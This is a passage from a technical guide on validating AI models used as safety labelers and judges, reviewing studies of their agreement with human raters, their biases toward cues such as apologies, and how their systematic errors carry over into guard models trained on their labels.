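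Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used the ratings of 112 of these people to test three OpenAI models. For each conversation, they calculated the share of raters who had called it unsafe, then measured how well each model's ratings correlated with that share (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation). GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59, higher than those of 81 percent of the individual raters. GPT-4o was at the 52nd percentile of raters and GPT-3.5 at the 34th.

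These models are long out of date, but their results still bear on how to validate a newer one. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-4's correlation was 0.47 when it gave a rating straight away and 0.59 when it had to analyze the conversation first, while GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the analysis. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and changing either one requires validating again.

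The second finding is that the data couldn't show whether GPT-4 agreed with some demographic groups more than others. Earlier work on the same data had shown that white men were more likely to rate conversations safe, and that Latinx and multiracial raters rated more of them unsafe. Movva and colleagues divided the 112 raters into ten groups by race and gender, but GPT-4's agreement with each group was within the range that a random group of the same size would produce. If over a hundred raters per item are too few to answer the question, a typical check with three raters can't answer it either. GPT-4 also failed to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe, so it couldn't have stood in for groups missing from the panel.

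GPT-4's disagreements with the majority weren't scattered at random either, and many of them involved advice on sensitive subjects.

### What recent studies found

The highest recent kappas come from a small, intensive check. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to score the reasoning and final answers of 15 language models. Each text got a score from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, and 4 or more counted as unsafe. To validate the judges, three people scored 80 of the same texts. Kappa between judge and person was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers, higher than the 0.62 and 0.68 between two people.

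The 1,600 scores come from 80 texts, each scored on 20 principles. They are weaker evidence than 1,600 independent scores would be, because scores for the same text are related, and many must also have been easy to give. A reply about poisoning someone's food has little to do with intellectual property or election interference, so people and judges alike would give it a 1 on those principles. The researchers also chose a balanced mix of safe and unsafe texts, which is sensible for a check of this size but doesn't reflect how often the judges are given each kind in practice.

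*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used a larger human-labeled sample and a harder task. Ten language models responded to 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health in each of 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 responses into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labeled 3,000 of the responses. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators themselves. It ranged from 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions, and from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

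Some of the disagreement probably came from the instructions. They count an appropriate refusal as "safe" but also have a separate label for refusals, so a polite refusal fits both. They also told annotators to choose "unsafe" if a response felt 60 percent unsafe, but GPT-4o's printed prompt has no such rule. Kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when Pattnayak and Chowdhuri penalized near misses less. In a separate review of 400 responses, they found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labeled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labeled unsafe. Its mistakes were more often too lenient than too strict, a difference that kappa doesn't measure.

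*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to label items for a benchmark in 13 language settings. Each model judged whether an item broke one safety rule drawn from a country's or region's AI regulations. The researchers kept an item only if at least four models agreed. Native speakers then checked 20 items of each of four types in every language, with ten people checking each item.

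On average, 81.6 percent of the individual human answers matched the models' label. The figure was 88.1 percent for simple requests but 72.6 percent for chatbot responses, which the researchers had written to be borderline between safe and unsafe. If about half of those responses were unsafe, 72.6 percent corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of the ten people instead, agreement on responses rose to 82.7 percent. It would have risen to about 89 percent if every rater had independently matched the label 72.6 percent of the time on every item. So on some items the people must have been evenly split or mostly rejected the models' label. They may have been wrong about some of these, since they weren't required to have expertise and the rules came from legal texts. But some labels were clearly still open to dispute after a unanimous or nearly unanimous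 vote of five strong models.

The lowest kappa, 0.56, comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label over two million chatbot responses by whether the chatbot complied, refused, asked for clarification, declined the dangerous part of a request and offered something harmless instead, followed a higher-priority instruction, or treated quoted text as data. One person labeled 105 responses and agreed with the final AI label on 72 (68.6 percent).

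The results for each label are much more informative than the total:

| Label chosen by the person | Responses | Same AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Quoted text treated as data | 4 | 0 |

The judge usually agreed with the person on the common labels but almost never on safe help. Of the 27 responses the person labeled safe help, the judge labeled 15 compliance, six refusal and one clarification. If the person was right, a researcher using the judge's labels would greatly undercount how often chatbots offer safe alternatives.

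But the person was sometimes wrong. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements with the help of an AI model. Of the 15 responses that the person had labeled "safe help" and the judge had labeled compliance, seven contained no visible refusal or limit, so the rubric gave little support for the person's label. Five clearly were safe help, and the other three couldn't be decided without the user's request, which neither the person nor the judge had seen. The person had mislabeled all four responses in the last row of the table. When there is only one rater, this kind of review is needed to find out who made the error in a disagreement.

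The judge had also labeled every response three times, with the instructions worded differently each time. Those runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, much higher than the judge's agreement with the person.

### When judges did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from researchers in Munich and Montreal, seems to contradict all of this. It reports that AI judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. The researchers collected the responses of four open chatbots to harmful requests, many of them disguised, and compared the verdicts of four AI judges with human labels.

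The paper's introduction gives 6,442 human labels, but the researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, which makes 6,642. They also reversed the percentages, reporting 78 percent of responses as harmful and 22 percent as harmless. The counts are 1,437 harmful (21.6 percent) and 5,205 harmless (78.4 percent). For the main test, they drew a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless.

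Much of the low accuracy comes from how the responses were chosen. The researchers first ran another AI judge over all the responses and sent people only the ones it flagged as harmful. They did this because most responses were plain refusals, and paying people to confirm that would have used up the budget. As a result, every harmless response in the test was one that the first judge had mislabeled. Similar judges are likely to mislabel the same responses, and the test excludes the easy refusals that they would have labeled correctly.

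The example dataset shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a second AI labeler catches and misses the same harmful items as the first, and also raises 90 false alarms, 70 of them on items that the first labeler also wrongly flagged. Its accuracy over all 10,000 items is 96.9 percent. Now suppose people label only the 870 items that the first labeler flagged, and the developer makes a balanced test from the 90 harmless ones and 90 of the harmful ones. On this test, the same second labeler gets all the harmful items right but only 20 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 61 percent.

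A selection like this also hides errors in the other direction. No person would review the 220 harmful items that the first labeler missed, so the test would leave out the entire blind spot in financial advice.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* still matters to anyone who relies on flagged responses, because people judged almost four in five of the responses flagged by the first judge to be harmless, and four other judges couldn't reliably pick out the harmless ones. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help much either. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong, which is a reason not to treat agreement among AI labelers as a substitute for human labels. But the figures apply to a hard, preselected set of responses, so they don't mean that AI judges are guessing on ordinary material.

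### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Human check | AI labeler and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hou and colleagues | 3 people, 80 texts, 20 scores each | kappa 0.71 and 0.74 | kappa 0.62 and 0.68 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 18 people, 3,000 responses | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 people per item, 20 items per type and language | 81.6% raw, 72.6% on responses | not reported |
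| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 1 person, 105 responses | 68.6% raw, kappa 0.56 | not measurable |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 labels, flagged responses only | slightly over 50% on a balanced subset | 95% in a review of 90 labels |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the AI labelers, because the spread probably comes more from the design of each study than from the labelers. The labelers do account for part of it, since Llama-3.1-8B is a much weaker model than the five that labeled BabelSafe.

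Raw agreement depends partly on the number of labels. Two people who agree that a response is acceptable can still disagree on whether it is compliance or safe help. Merging those two labels in the system-prompt study removes the 15 disagreements between them and raises raw agreement from 68.6 to 82.9 percent, even though the judge's behavior is the same.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. BabelSafe used the same five models and the same kind of human check for its simple requests and its borderline responses, and the results differed by more than 15 points. Discarding items on which the models disagreed presumably raised both figures, because people would have found those items hardest too. Keeping only flagged responses lowers agreement.

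Sample size also accounts for some of the differences. With 105 responses, the margin of error on 68.6 percent is about nine points in either direction. The result for safe help, 5 out of 27, would be poor even at the top of its margin of error, about 37 percent.

### Can an AI labeler replace a person?

The best argument for AI labelers is that people don't agree with each other very well. In *Chain of Risk*, the judges matched people better than people matched each other. In *IndicSafe*, model-human and human-human agreement were nearly equal, and on DICES even GPT-4 was closer to the average view than most individual raters. If a developer would let another person from the same pool label the data, it seems inconsistent to reject a model that agrees with the pool just as well.

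Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned this argument into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It asks whether the AI labeler represents the group at least as well as a member of the group does, and it works like this:

1. At least three people and the AI labeler label the same sample of items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the AI labeler, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
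3. Whoever has the larger share wins the item. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. The researcher works out the percentage of items that each of them won, and subtracts a margin from the person's percentage because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
5. A significance test determines whether the AI labeler's percentage is higher than the person's reduced percentage by more than luck would explain.
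6. The researcher repeats this with each person set aside in turn and corrects for the number of tests. The AI labeler passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The test has advantages over kappa alone. It needs only a modest sample, includes a human baseline, and requires the researcher to choose in advance how much accuracy to trade for lower cost. It also measures the model and the person against the same remaining group of annotators, so their results are comparable.

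But the alternative annotator test still averages over items. Suppose three people label a sample from the example dataset, and each mislabels 5 percent of the items at random. Any two of them agree on 90.5 percent of items, while the AI labeler agrees with each of them on 92.2 percent. Like the judges in *Chain of Risk*, the AI labeler matches people better than they match each other, in this case because its overall error rate is lower than theirs. In the test, it would win or tie on about 97 percent of items, while the person set aside would do so on 96 percent. With a large enough sample, it would pass even without a margin.

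Restricting the test to financial advice only partly solves the problem. The labeler would win or tie on about 84 percent of items and the person on 96 percent. That 12-point gap is too large for the crowd workers' margin, so the labeler would fail. With the experts' margin of 20 points and a few hundred items, it would pass despite missing nine out of ten harmful items, because most financial advice in the dataset is harmless and easy to label. The developer would have to run the test on the harmful items alone, where people are right 95 percent of the time and the labeler 10 percent, so the labeler would fail with any reasonable margin.

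## Finding the patterns in the disagreement

Splitting the example dataset by subject exposes its blind spot because the table has a row for financial advice. With real data, a developer doesn't know in advance which rows to include, and some faults are unrelated to subject. The best place to start is with the items that the AI labeler and the people labeled differently. Random errors will have little in common. If many of the items share a phrase, a subject or a language, or if the labeler nearly always errs in the same direction, the fault is probably systematic.

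### Surface cues

Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so safe responses often contain apologies. A labeler may come to treat the apology as evidence of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 AI judges for this and similar biases. They paired responses with copies that differed in one respect. One copy opened with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but then argued, like the original, that chemtrails are real. The two are equally harmful, so a good judge should call a tie.

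GPT-4 Turbo almost always picked the apologetic copy as safer. The copies' win rate exceeded the originals' by 97 percentage points, and the gap was 83 points with GPT-4o as the judge. Command R instead favored the originals by 49 points. In a more realistic test comparing two different chatbots, adding an apology to all of one chatbot's responses raised its win rate by as much as 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Fake citations tended to count against a response. Length made little difference when the extra words added no content, although many researchers believe that AI judges favor long answers.

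The usual validation figures wouldn't have revealed any of this. Across 2,303 pairs of responses, the judges agreed with the human majority 62 to 71 percent of the time, and no judge reached 60 percent on self-harm. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but favored the apologetic copies by 66 points, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest and was barely affected by the apologies. If most of the safe responses in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge that checks only for apologies will score well on it.

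These judges date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models have similar problems. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single crowd worker, the rates were 6 and 10 percent. All seven language models flagged comments containing "you" too often.

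This tendency can reverse a research finding. The crowd's labels showed toxicity falling slightly with each level of replies, but Haiku's showed it rising by 0.93 percentage points because people address each other more often deep in a thread. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise, but showing Haiku the comment being answered made the rise larger. Haiku showed the same tendency on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in dialogues between people and chatbots, so this cue may matter little for chatbot data.

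A developer can test a suspected cue by adding it to a few hundred items, or removing it, and relabeling them. Some labels will change by chance, but about as many should change from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe. If adding an apology to 200 responses changes 9 labels to unsafe and 8 to safe, there is no sign that the apology biases the labeler. If it changes 2 to unsafe and 40 to safe, the labeler is relying on the apology.

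### Subject and language

Overt harm seems easier for AI labelers to recognize than bad advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges GPT-4o mini's responses to two sets of requests. The first set asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The second dealt with violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The researchers also translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge answered several questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

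| Requests | Raw agreement on safety, by language | Krippendorff's alpha, by language |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and automated decisions | 74–79% | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Violence, crime and self-harm | 90–92% | 0.42 to 0.61 |

An alpha near zero means that the judges agreed on which responses were unsafe no more than chance would predict, even though their raw agreement was 74 percent or more. Suppose five judges call all 100 responses safe and a sixth calls 60 of them unsafe. Raw agreement, averaged over all pairs of judges, is 80 percent, but no two judges call the same response unsafe, and alpha is about −0.1. The advice produced a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly labeled it safe.

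The study had no human reference labels, so it can't show which side was right. Someone who kept only the majority verdict would have discarded Haiku's differing verdict, which may have been the only sign of a blind spot the other five shared. If one judge consistently disagrees with the others on a subject, people should label a sample from that subject.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts closely and found that it was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. For example, when the chatbot predicted someone's credit score in one confident sentence, Gemini often failed to notice that a warning was missing. In one case it labeled the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but the English original safe. A developer looking for blind spots should therefore test the labeler on some responses whose only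 fault is an omission.

### Leaning toward "safe" or "unsafe"

Two labelers can be about equally accurate and still produce very different datasets. For *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu combined seven safety test sets into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag each item.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
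| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini differ by only two points in accuracy. But if their error rates stayed the same on the example dataset, where one item in ten is harmful, Gemma would wrongly flag 2,448 harmless items and miss 75 harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini would wrongly flag 513 and miss 249. The training data for a guard model that used Gemma's labels would therefore have almost five times as many harmless items marked harmful as it would with GPT-4.1 mini's labels, but less than a third as many harmful items marked safe.

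Guard models can also be strongly biased toward labeling items safe. In Hu's test, ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses are probably harms outside the policy rather than errors in applying it.

The form of the question can cause part of a lean. Hu had the models answer (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", then swapped the letters for four models on three of the test sets. The lean reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B, which were apparently biased toward one of the letters. Rewording the policy reversed the lean in only 1 of 12 cases. Swapping the letters is an easy check, and averaging the two versions would cancel much of the effect.

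If a labeler gives scores instead of only verdicts, the developer can correct an overall tendency to flag too much or too little by moving the cutoff. This won't fix a labeler's reliance on a surface cue, because the labeler can flag the right number of comments and still flag the wrong ones. When Yue and Vance adjusted the cutoff so that Haiku flagged exactly as many comments as the crowd did, the false rise in toxicity was smaller but still there.

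Models from one developer may also share a bias. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. Google's Gemini and Gemma models gave lower ratings than people did for nearly every attribute, by up to about one point, whereas several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human average or slightly above it. Two models from one company may therefore be a poor check on each other's labels.

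### Overuse of default labels

Labeling instructions often include a fallback for unclear cases. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They instructed the models to choose "Other" for an unclear topic, "Neutral" for an unclear sentiment, and "No" for unclear hatefulness or sarcasm. The models labeled 95.4 percent of comments "No" for hatefulness and 96.4 percent "No" for sarcasm.

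Most comments aren't hateful, so these percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Better evidence comes from 500 comments that people also labeled. On average, the models missed 79.9 percent of the 46 comments that people marked as hateful and 75 percent of the 35 they marked as sarcastic. Claude used the defaults less than the other models and marked 33 comments as sarcastic, close to the human total, though these may not be the same comments that people marked.

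All four models answered "No" (not sarcastic) for most of the comments they all labeled, and they never all called the same comment sarcastic. Raw agreement therefore looked excellent, but chance-corrected agreement was almost zero.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the fallback rule, which may well have contributed. But the human labelers followed the same instructions and used the defaults less, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible cause is the models' weaker grasp of Bengali slang and irony. To separate the two, a developer could have the models relabel a sample with "unclear" as an extra option. If many items move from "No" to "unclear", the fallback rule was hiding the models' uncertainty. If they stay at "No", the models don't recognize the content.

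Safety labeling usually has a default too, even if no one wrote it down. When the invented labeler found no category for the cryptocurrency advice, it labeled the advice "safe". If "no category fits" had been a separate label, the item would have gone to a person.

### Recovering a labeler's rules

All the checks so far require someone to suspect a pattern first. Oesterling and colleagues developed a method, Annotator Policy Models, that can find patterns nobody had thought of. It approximates the rules a labeler seems to follow, using only the labels. For BeaverTails, it worked like this:

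1. **Build a list of concepts.** GPT-4o read through the dataset and listed every word or phrase relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
2. **Mark which concepts appear in each item.** A program compared the meaning of each text with each concept and marked about ten per item. The marks record only that a text mentions a weapon, for instance, and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
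3. **Fit a simple model to one labeler's decisions.** The model assumes that an item is safe unless certain concepts appear. One version adds up a weight for each concept. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions ammunition and gives instructions".
4. **Compare two labelers.** The program removes the rules they share and prints the rest.

The third step reproduces a labeler's decisions imperfectly. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the simple models predicted between 71 and 83 percent of the labels from five AI labelers. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, the rules caught only 47 percent of the items it had labeled unsafe. The rules can suggest where to look, but the lack of a rule about a concept doesn't prove that the labeler ignores it.

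To test the comparison, the researchers created two labelers with known policies by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. They told "Alice" to treat weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's were all about weapons. The test was easy because the difference between the labelers was large and the list contained plenty of concepts for both subjects.

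Real labelers differ less neatly but still differ a lot. Each pair of the five AI labelers disagreed on between 10 and 20 percent of the BeaverTails items, even when both came from the same model family.

In the example dataset, a developer would fit one model to the AI labels and another to the reference labels on the same items. A rule such as "unsafe if the text mentions investing and borrowing" should appear only in the second model. That would point to the blind spot even if no one had thought to split the data by subject. The developer would then edit a few such items to remove the borrowing and have both the people and the AI labeler judge them again. If only the people's labels change, the AI labeler is overlooking the borrowing.

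The method can fail at the first step, when a model lists the concepts that rules can use. A model that doesn't treat financial advice as a safety matter may leave out investing and borrowing, and then no rule can include them. Oesterling and colleagues recommend adding concepts by hand. The rules use only what is present in a text, so an omission such as "gives no warning" has to be listed as a separate concept. Comparing two AI labelers also won't reveal a blind spot that both have.

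### What to do about a disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement and propose a different response to each. They applied their method to the human ratings in DICES and found examples of all three.

| Cause | Example from DICES | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Raters marked a good response unsafe because the user had behaved badly | Clarify the instructions, check the raters' work and relabel |
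| Unclear policy | Raters differed on whether changing the subject is enough, or whether a follow-up question invites more harmful talk | Write a rule for the case and relabel |
| Different values | A chatbot answered a flat-earth believer kindly and changed the subject, which Millennials tended to find unsafe and older raters tended to accept | Decide whose view the dataset follows, or record both |

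The rules show what two labelers disagree about, but not why. It makes sense to start with the explanation that is easiest to test. If an AI labeler seems to be judging the user instead of the response, the developer can reword the instruction and have it relabel a sample. If the policy doesn't mention the case, the developer can add a rule and see whether the labelers then agree. If the labelers understand a clear rule and still object to the result, they probably disagree about values, and further rewording will only hide that disagreement.

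The cryptocurrency advice looks like a case of unclear policy, because version 3.2 has no rule on financial harm. If the labeler still misses most of the harmful advice after someone adds a rule, the cause may be a lack of financial knowledge, which the table doesn't list. A labeler without knowledge of leverage can't identify the added risk of investing borrowed money, however clear the rule is. The developer would then need a stronger model or a human expert.

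Majority voting treats all these causes of disagreement alike. To find out what it removes, Oesterling and colleagues fitted one set of rules to the majority label of all the DICES raters and a separate set to the majority label within each demographic group. Most groups had distinct rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The overall majority labels omit these objections, so a model trained on those labels can't learn about them.

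Suppose that 16 of 20 raters from one group object to a response, along with 16 of the 80 other raters. The majority label is "safe", by 68 votes to 32. Storing the 32 percent preserves the overall level of disagreement, but only separate figures for each group show that one group objected at four times the rate of the rest.

As a remedy, the researchers suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. A guard model would then reflect more groups' safety concerns, but it would also be stricter, since the added rules can only mark more items as unsafe. This would not help groups that consider the majority too strict, such as people who want frank information about drugs or sex. The added rules can also include misreadings of the task, so someone should review them before they are added.

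### Whose judgments AI labelers resemble

If people's values differ, an AI labeler may agree more with some groups than with others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. For each text, it compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from each demographic group.

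Overall, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters, and they matched men and women about equally well. The differences were modest. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind most developers use for labeling, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving a little under a fifth of the probability by one step on the five-point rating scale.

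The researchers also told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This tended to move the instruction-trained models' answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. A developer who can't recruit Black raters therefore shouldn't substitute a model prompted to answer as one.

Other studies only partly agree. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, models' judgments were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern held on three datasets, but on a fourth the closest groups varied by model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models leaned toward majority groups in some datasets and minority groups in others. Even where the leaning was statistically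 significant, the probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 46 and 55 percent. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task significantly predicted agreement with people.

None of these three studies used ratings of chatbot safety. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examined safety, but for images and with a small model whose ratings bore little relation to those of any group. Describing the group in the prompt helped only slightly and inconsistently.

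On this evidence, some datasets have demographic leanings, but these are usually small on average. The effects of apologies, the word "you" and the subject are much larger, so a developer with a limited budget should check those first. A small average can still hide a large difference on particular content, such as slang that one community finds harmless. It is worth asking people from that community to label such material.

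### Value judgments in the policy itself

A labeler can follow its policy perfectly and still produce labels that many people would reject, because the policy itself makes moral choices. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant to leave some of these choices to the user. The guard model's strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores for both modes. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on two test sets of prompts:

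| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The model's verdicts are the same in both columns, and only the treatment of controversial items changes. Strict mode suits Aegis, whose policy is strict, and loose mode suits OpenAI's more permissive policy. Guard models with only two labels don't offer this choice. NemoGuard, one such model, still scored about 81 on both test sets, nearly matching Qwen3Guard's better mode on OpenAI's set but falling ten points below its better mode on Aegis.

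However, the Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt tests is inflated, because it uses whichever mode scored better on each test. With either mode fixed for all seven, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard model. Users who know which policy they want can choose the right mode, but others shouldn't expect a score of 90.

The two modes differed more on prompts than on responses. The Qwen team suspects this reflects two approaches to risk. Some dataset makers let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop such prompts before the chatbot sees them. Neither approach is a mistake, but mixing their labels in one training set gives the guard model contradictory examples.

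Political content makes the role of the policy even clearer. The Qwen team built its own Chinese test set on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on the prompts in strict mode, and none of the seven other guard models reached 50. Most of the seven did far better on the other Chinese prompt tests, so they had probably learned different rules about which political statements are harmful, though some may simply be poor at Chinese. A low score on this test set therefore partly measures disagreement with the Qwen team's policy.

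The "controversial" label is also weak because it marks items on which stricter and looser models disagreed, and no one asked a range of people whether they disagreed too. The team made these models by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. (The technical report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a model stricter, so anyone copying the method should test this first.) Some controversial items may just be hard to classify, and some items that divide people sharply may have received the same label from both models. A developer can check by having a varied panel rate a sample from each of the three labels. If the label works, the panel should be split most often on the controversial items.

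Even with a third label for controversial responses, someone eventually has to decide whether to treat them as safe or unsafe. When the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train a small chatbot, one version of the reward gave 1 point for a safe response and 0 for anything else, so controversial responses scored the same as unsafe ones.

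## How a labeler's errors pass into the model trained on its labels

A student, the model trained on a teacher's labels, learns which features of the text predict those labels rather than storing each label separately. It then applies those features to items the teacher never labeled. The student therefore tends to inherit only the teacher's errors that follow a pattern.

### Why random errors fade and blind spots remain

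Take a group of items that look alike to the student, and let *p* be the chance that an item in the group is truly harmful. Suppose that the labeler gets each item wrong with probability *e*, whatever the item says. An item can then end up with the label "harmful" because it is harmful and the labeler was right, or because it is harmless and the labeler was wrong:

```
chance of a "harmful" label = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p
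```

If *e* is 0.1, a group with *p* = 0.9 gets the label "harmful" 82 percent of the time, and a group with *p* = 0.3 gets it 34 percent of the time. A group with *p* = 0.5 gets it exactly half the time, whatever the value of *e*. As long as *e* is below one half, "harmful" is the more common label exactly when *p* is above one half. A student that predicts the more common label will therefore have the same decision boundary as it would with perfect labels.

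Random errors still shrink the distance between *p* and one half by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many items to learn which side of one half a group is on. That is 14 percent more items at an error rate of 3.1 percent, twice as many at 15 percent, and 25 times as many at 40 percent. A developer who uses a cutoff other than one half also has to adjust it. Suppose a guard model should block anything with at least a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it learned from labels with *e* = 0.1, it will give an item with exactly a 20 percent chance a score of 0.26, so the developer has to raise the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.26.

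The formula also assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. If a labeler missed 22 percent of harmful items at random and flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, the probability of a "harmful" label would reach one half at *p* = 0.64 rather than 0.5. The student would be too lenient on borderline items, though not on clear ones.

In a blind spot, a labeler is wrong more than half the time. The labeler in the example dataset mislabels 90 percent of the harmful financial advice, so most of that advice has the wrong label. Training the student on more of this data only increases its confidence in the wrong label.

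The table compares the example dataset, which has 310 wrong labels, with a dataset that has the same number of wrong labels placed at random. The comparison assumes that every item is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, that the student can recognize both harm and financial advice, and that the student gives each kind of item the label that kind most often has in its training data.

| | 310 random errors | The example dataset's 310 errors |
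|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice labeled unsafe | 97% | 10% |
| Other harmful items labeled unsafe | 97% | 95% |
| Harmless items labeled unsafe | 3% | 1% |
| Student's errors on 10,000 new items | 0 | 200 |

This idealized student makes no mistakes when trained on the labels with random errors. When trained on the example dataset, it makes 200 mistakes, each time labeling harmful financial advice as safe. Its accuracy is 98 percent, higher than the labeler's 96.9 percent, because it doesn't reproduce the labeler's scattered errors. But the labeler caught 10 percent of the harmful financial advice, and the student catches none because it treats those 20 correct labels as noise. If the 20 items had something in common, such as an obvious fraud, the student could learn the exception and still catch them. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the student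 was better than the labeler.

The same problem affects anyone who uses AI labels to estimate a quantity. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three labelers. One was 85 percent accurate and erred at random. The other two were about 94 percent accurate, but their misses depended on the item's group. One of these two missed 3 percent of the positive items in one group and 30 percent in the other. If half of the items in each group were positive, its labels would show positive rates of 48.5 and 35 percent, even though the true rates were equal. The 85 percent labeler would show 50 percent for both groups.

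### Which errors look random to a student

A language model run at temperature zero normally gives the same text the same label every time, so most of its errors are not, strictly speaking, random. They follow some pattern in the text, however obscure, and their effect on training depends on whether the student model can represent that pattern.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for students with a fixed set of features whose output depends linearly on the labels. In the simplest case, the labeler's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The average squared errors are then:

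```
labeler = representable part + unrepresentable part
student = representable part + the student's own floor
```

A student's floor is the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its labeler when the part of the labeler's error that it filters out is larger than this floor. Li and Cai give an example with two cases. The labelers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the labelers' largest errors.

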